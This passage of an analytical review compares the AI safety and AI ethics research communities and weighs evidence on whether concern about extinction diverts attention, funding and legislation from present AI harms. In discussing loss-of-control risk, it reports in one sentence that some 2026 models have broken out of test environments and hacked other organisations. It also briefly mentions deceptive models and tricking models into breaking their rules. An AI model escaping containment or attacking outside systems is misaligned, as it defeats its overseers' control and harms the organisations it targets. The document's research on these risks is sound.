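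Adding Grace, who publishes on both subjects and has written with Ana and Elif, brings the two groups closer. Homophily stays at 83% if the calculation covers only specialists, but it falls to 5/8, or 63%, if her two links count as crossing between fields.

Roytburg and Miller seem to have left mixed authors like Grace out of their homophily figures. They report 73.5% for safety, 68.2% for ethics and 83.1% overall, which are exactly consistent if every link to a mixed author is excluded. Yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. The overall figure therefore probably covers only collaborations among specialists and overstates how separate the fields are.

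Some of their other results also suggest a milder divide. They counted how many pairs of researchers are linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are linked, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, so the two groups are somewhat separate. But the share is even lower, at 15.0%, for pairs in which both people study ethics, which suggests that ethics is itself a scattered field.

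Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network rather than of the split between the two fields. They acknowledge that co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

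### Whether the fields discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers contain instead of who wrote them. They compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. A language model read the full texts and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and the other for how far it combines the concerns of both. Of the papers with a full text available, 95.4% scored 1 or 2 on both. The remaining 163 fell into three groups:

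- 72 combined concerns from both fields without really discussing the other field's positions;
- 59 did both;
- 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its views.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but low scores can't show a refusal. Someone writing about a more accurate robot sensor has no particular reason to discuss debates in AI ethics. An ethics paper about alignment training could also get the lowest engagement score, because using the other field's topics or methods did not count. And 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers do refer to the other field at least in passing.

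The papers were also hard to score. When the researchers scored 272 of them themselves, their agreement with the model was only fair to moderate. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure is not a fully independent check. But the result is lopsided enough that a few wrong scores would not change it much.

The same researchers read the titles and abstracts and found that the two fields share many problems, which they approach from different directions:

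- **Opaque models.** Ethics researchers ask whether a person refused a loan can understand and challenge the decision. Safety researchers trace the computations inside a model so that they can monitor and control it.
- **Poor tests.** Both complain that benchmarks often don't measure what they claim to. In ethics the worry is unequal results, and in safety it is hidden flaws or dangerous abilities.
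- **Human values.** Both study how to find out what people want and build it into a system.
- **Weak rules.** Ethics researchers mostly want to know who is liable for harm, while safety researchers want systems to stay reliable throughout their use.
- **Training data.** Ethics researchers ask where the data came from and whether its owners agreed. Safety researchers study what a model memorises from it.
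- **Changing conditions.** A system that was fair or accurate in testing may stop being so when the people or situations it deals with change.

Addressing one field's concerns can also worsen another's. Safety researchers worry that a company can't stop misuse of a model once anyone can download it, but keeping the model private lets the company decide who may use it and at what price, which worries ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many papers on this conflict but few technical proposals for resolving it.

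Papers that engage with the other field are mostly about values. Around 31% of the 59 papers that discuss the other field and combine its concerns with their own deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with making models resistant to attack, though a fifth of the disengaged papers do. The two fields may also be moving closer. The wording of their abstracts has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety abstracts have come to resemble ethics abstracts. Some of this may be due to authors using the same AI writing tools.

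### Misuse and loss of control in ethics research

Ethics research also has gaps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled each paper with up to three risks. They used the label "bias in automated decision-making" 843 times, but they used the malicious-use labels on their ethics list a combined 33 times. Twelve of those 33 were for impersonation, such as deepfakes, and seven were for cyberattacks and tricking a model into breaking its rules. Only their safety list had labels for help with making weapons and for loss of control.

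Some ethics researchers have considered and rejected concerns about loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 26 ethics papers that mainly rejected the other field's views, compared with 6 safety papers. For example, they cite *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, for the argument that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they often do. They also quote an unnamed author who called these fears "an extremely premature set of concerns".

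In 2022 this fairly described much of the software that police forces and employers had bought. It is a poor argument about the models of 2026, some of which have broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The separate objection that talk of future catastrophe hides present harm does not depend on what the models can do.

Only about 1.5% of ethics papers openly reject concerns about long-term risks. Most ethics researchers write about other subjects. The experts who had long-term risks cut from the EU guidelines were therefore unusual in taking a position on them.

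### Labour, environmental and military harms

The table shows how often two of the teams recorded each harm. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could give a paper several labels, so their column may count the same paper more than once.

| Harm | Usual field | Silva and Oduro: papers | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh: labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | Ethics | 1,778 | 843 for biased decisions alone |
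| Labour: data workers, surveillance at work, lost jobs and skills | Ethics | 58 | 62 |
| Environment: energy, data centres, waste, climate | Ethics | 33, including other effects on society | 35 |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Safety | 1, on biological risk | 21 |
| Loss of control, including deceptive models | Safety | 16 | 104 |
| Military use of AI | Neither | No category | No category |

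Labour and environmental harms get little attention. Together they are the main subject of about 2% of ethics papers in the larger study, and neither team's safety list has a heading for them. Labour does come up in arguments between the fields. About 5 of the 32 papers that reject the other field's views discuss the exploitation of workers, compared with 1 of the 59 that try to bring the fields together.

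The figures for weapons and loss of control are much higher in the second column, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied far fewer papers. This is partly because papers could have more than one label, but their safety papers also include preprints from laboratories and nonprofits, which Silva and Oduro left out. Research on these dangers probably appears mostly outside the big conferences, so the 28 conference papers understate how much exists.

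There are no comparable figures for military harm. Roytburg and Miller included "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" among their safety keywords, but did not report how many papers matched them. The other teams may have counted a paper on autonomous weapons under regulation, moral philosophy or something else. Such research does not clearly belong to either field. European legislators also left purely military AI out of the AI Act.

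### How broad "AI safety" should be

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that "AI safety" should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would remove much of the boundary between the research vocabularies. They argue against two narrower definitions. One limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems. The other limits it to the methods of safety engineering, in which specialists list a machine's hazards, estimate how likely each one is and reduce the total risk. They say a good definition should explain why existing safety research belongs together and help to reduce harm.

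Most technical safety research uses today's models and is not specific to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both, so it would be odd to define AI safety in a way that includes research on one but not the other. Defining AI safety as engineering would exclude some of the field's founding work, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

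Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent. The second considers only projects on future catastrophes, and the third only engineering projects. The first should prevent the most harm, because it can choose any project open to the others and many more. They answer the worry that catastrophe research would lose out under the first approach by saying it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't.

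They therefore argue that research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that safety funders should be open to projects unrelated to catastrophe.

Even this definition would leave much AI ethics research on justice, power and legitimacy outside AI safety, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that such research often does not aim to reduce harm. The questions it studies can arise when, for example, a welfare office's software wrongly cuts off someone's benefits. That person may want an explanation and compensation, and may ask whether the office had any right to let software decide.

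The assumption that a broad community would rank projects well is weak. Reviewers would have to compare biased hiring, which is well documented, with a catastrophe that has never happened, and they have no agreed way to do so. They might well favour whatever is easier to measure. A separate field with its own reviewers and funders protects work that they would rank low. Few conference papers cover dangerous capabilities and loss of control, which suggests that this protection may be needed, though the number is low partly because researchers publish this work elsewhere.

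People on the ethics side also have reasons to stay separate. Silva and Oduro do not want readers to take their findings as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems but accept that merging the communities could dilute ideas worth pursuing independently.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are most convincing about who gets to advise governments. If ministers ask for experts on AI safety and hear only from people who study catastrophe, none of their advisers will know much about biased hiring software. The argument is weaker for laboratories and research funds, which have to specialise. A specialised body can avoid misleading people by stating which harms it covers, as the British government did for its renamed institute when it ruled out work on bias.

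## Whether attention to one set of risks takes it from another

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. In May, leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many people who work on AI ethics replied that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from current harms. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", meaning that the groups that suffer most from current harms have to wait until somebody has dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

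Concern about extinction has taken attention from present harms only if somebody dropped or refused work on a present harm because extinction took its place. A rise in worry about extinction does not establish this, and neither does a small budget for research on discrimination. It could be true of the public, lawmakers or funders. Voters can worry about both at once, but funders cannot spend the same money on both, so evidence about one group is of little use in judging the others.

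Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspapers and blogs. In their version, talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. They think most of these links are weak. They argue, for example, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing down risks. Their list of critics also includes Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, so at least one large AI company preferred to talk about present problems. But one of the co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, and they rely largely on single examples, which are weaker evidence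 than experiments or counts.

### Public opinion and the news

The best evidence on opinion comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with opening lines, all about either AI catastrophe, AI's present problems or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

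Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows the average change after participants read the headlines about catastrophe.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
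| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is negative, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in June also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

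The experiments' five headlines are a weak imitation of months of news, and by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of talk about extinction. Participants could also give both kinds of harm the top score, whereas a newspaper editor or a minister has to choose. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, is more careful, accepting them as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

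Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI more than warnings about extinction do.

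Newspapers also kept covering present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Harms to society were the largest category, while existential risks made up about 7% of the total. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, pieces on short-term risks increased more than pieces on long-term ones.

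The Swedish study suggests that debate about AI's dangers grew as a whole. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) supports this, reporting that danger-related wording rose from 1.76% to 2.19% after ChatGPT's release. But these comparisons are between the periods before and after that release in November 2022. The extinction statement came six months later, so they cannot isolate its effect.

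### What lawmakers did

Even if the public had changed its mind, lawmakers might not have followed. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. When the public wrote more about AI in general or its economic side, Congress tended to write more about AI afterwards. More public talk about ethics had no such effect. Members wrote about ethics almost as often as innovation (413 messages against 417), but apparently not because the public had raised it.

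In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 US federal documents about AI, both proposed and adopted, from January 2020 to January 2026. One document can be counted in several rows.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
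| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Discrimination received less attention than weapons but much more than AI with its own goals, the danger most closely tied to talk of extinction. Officials discussed discrimination in detail in just over 40% of the documents that mention it, and the share for weapons was about the same. The environment and jobs received much less attention, but they also get little in AI ethics research, so talk of extinction isn't needed to explain the gap.

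The count covers the whole period at once, so it cannot show whether anything changed after May 2023. It also leaves out general laws, such as those against discrimination at work. MIT, whose researchers developed the classification, warns that the language model tends to overstate coverage where there is little.

Congress continued to hold hearings on present harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. One of the later hearings was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes.

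American states have passed more AI laws than Congress. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) counts 589 state bills on private companies' use of AI in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. Extinction risk did not dominate the states' agenda. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, sorted 210 bills from 2025 by subject. About 12% were on high-risk automated decisions and 10% on employment, compared with 5% on "AI safety" and 3% on frontier or foundation models.

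The laws that passed seem to give the distraction argument more support. In 2025 California and New York adopted laws on severe risks from frontier models, and in 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill with yearly outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same four duties in most such legislation: write a safety framework, publish it, assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risk. Colorado scaled back its broad law against algorithmic discrimination before any other state had adopted one like it. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes a "near total collapse" of such protection.

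But Colorado's law had other opponents. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups attacked it as a threat to innovation, and President Trump singled it out in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. His administration opposed state laws on frontier models too. In the first half of 2026, states also adopted 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI, all about present harms. States seem to have moved from one kind of present harm to others that both parties could agree to regulate. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed to this shift, since Trump's order exempted child safety.

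Some laws and orders covered both kinds of harm, which shows that lawmakers did not have to choose between them. President Biden's 2023 order addressed discrimination as well as weapons, and the EU AI Act sets duties for both hiring tools and frontier models.

Diversion is easier to find where a body works from a short list of risks. At the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about severe dangers and one was about harm to society. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally picks a global problem, just as climate summits say little about habitat loss. That is a fair defence of a two-day meeting but a weaker one of the lists that followed. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice moved discrimination off the compulsory list, and the British government told its institute not to focus on bias. Both were decisions that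 a particular body would give a present harm less attention than severe dangers.

Even these cases don't prove that talk of extinction was the cause. The British government was at least as interested in crime and national security, and by then some British lawmakers had taken up the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from near-term dangers. These included cyberattacks, terrorist content and child abuse images, and much of the institute's work came to focus on them.

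### Where the money would have gone

In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a 2021 post, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that donors to AI safety would not otherwise have paid for AI ethics. A fund created to prevent human extinction would probably spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war instead. Alexander compares worries to goods. Some are substitutes, so more of one means less demand for the other. Others are complements. For example, a newspaper series on police violence probably makes readers more interested in police who fake evidence. Alexander thinks few worries compete, and doubts that short-term and long-term AI risks do.

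This argument is about motives and includes no figures, but it is consistent with how the largest private donor, Open Philanthropy, categorized its AI grants. The heading it used would not have covered a study of biased hiring software.

Funders of AI ethics didn't withdraw after the extinction statement either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford also renewed its support for the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, giving it $1.1 million over two years after an earlier grant of $1 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms, but didn't say by when they would give it. Talk of extinction may have made all of AI seem more urgent to these funders, though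 they might have given even more without it.

Research on one set of risks can take public money from research on another, because a ministry can spend the same budget on either. The British institute is the strongest example, since its budget kept growing after ministers excluded bias from its work. The American grant cancellations of 2025 cost researchers on bias far more, but they are a poor example because officials cancelled the grants out of opposition to diversity programmes, not to pay for research on loss of control.

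Researchers' moves between fields are harder to trace because grant databases don't record them. A student who would have studied discrimination may choose alignment because it has more jobs. Conference papers provide indirect evidence. Ethics kept roughly the same share of accepted papers between 2020 and 2025 while safety grew, so most of the new safety authors probably came from elsewhere in machine learning or from outside the field.

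### Whether the label changes support

None of this shows whether the words themselves matter. To find out, a researcher could show people a bill that requires companies to test their most powerful models before release and report the results. One group would see it as the "AI Safety Act", another as the "AI Security Act" and a third as the "Responsible AI Act". The rest of the text would be identical, so any difference in support would come from the name.

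*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that comes fairly close to isolating the effect of a name. It tests whether people prefer proposals to strengthen their safety over proposals to strengthen innovation, and whether the preference is stronger among those who see AI as a risk to society. But a law that puts safety first has different aims from one that puts innovation first, so even a large effect would reflect those aims rather than the names. Trippenbach and colleagues also changed the harm they described, and Hoes and Gilardi changed the news, so neither of those experiments isolates the effect of a name.

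In an experiment that changes only a bill's title, people who see the full text may ignore the title, and people who see only the title will guess at the contents. They might expect "security" to mean police powers, for example. Most voters never read the bill, so such guesses may be the main way a name affects support. A good experiment would include both the full-text and title-only versions and ask people what they thought the law did.

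### The opposite complaint

People who worry about catastrophe sometimes argue the reverse, that a focus on present harms delayed preparation for severe ones. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* objects to dismissing the danger this way. As its title suggests, a sufficiently bad disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. This is a good reason to study extinction, but it doesn't establish that *Nature* or anyone else delayed such work.

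*Regulating AI* (2026) offers some evidence of neglect. It compares reports by American state committees on AI with research on how people use computers, and finds that the committees gave significantly less emphasis to unlikely but severe scenarios. By comparison, 44% of the reports and 46% of relevant papers discussed misinformation. But the committees may have thought the severe scenarios too improbable, or a matter for the federal government. The gap is no better evidence of displacement than the low number of federal documents on jobs.

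In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A narrower law followed in 2025, about a year later. Newsom's main worry about the vetoed bill was the burden on the state's AI companies, which has nothing to do with present harms. He also objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive as the largest ones, which is closer to the complaint that attention to one set of risks takes it from another.

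In Europe the delay was longer. The Commission's expert group cut its passage on long-term risks in 2019, and the 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Such duties did not apply until August 2025. But the members who wanted the passage removed thought superintelligence was unrealistic, and would presumably have objected to it even if space had been unlimited. Keeping the passage might have started some research earlier, but it would not have required any company to test a model.

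The complaint is no stronger when applied to money. The Ford Foundation supports work on inequality and civil rights, and probably would not have funded alignment research even if nobody had been worried about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could test the complaint directly for public opinion, since one group read only about present harms. The complaint would be supported if that group became less concerned about catastrophe, but their article focuses on the distraction argument.
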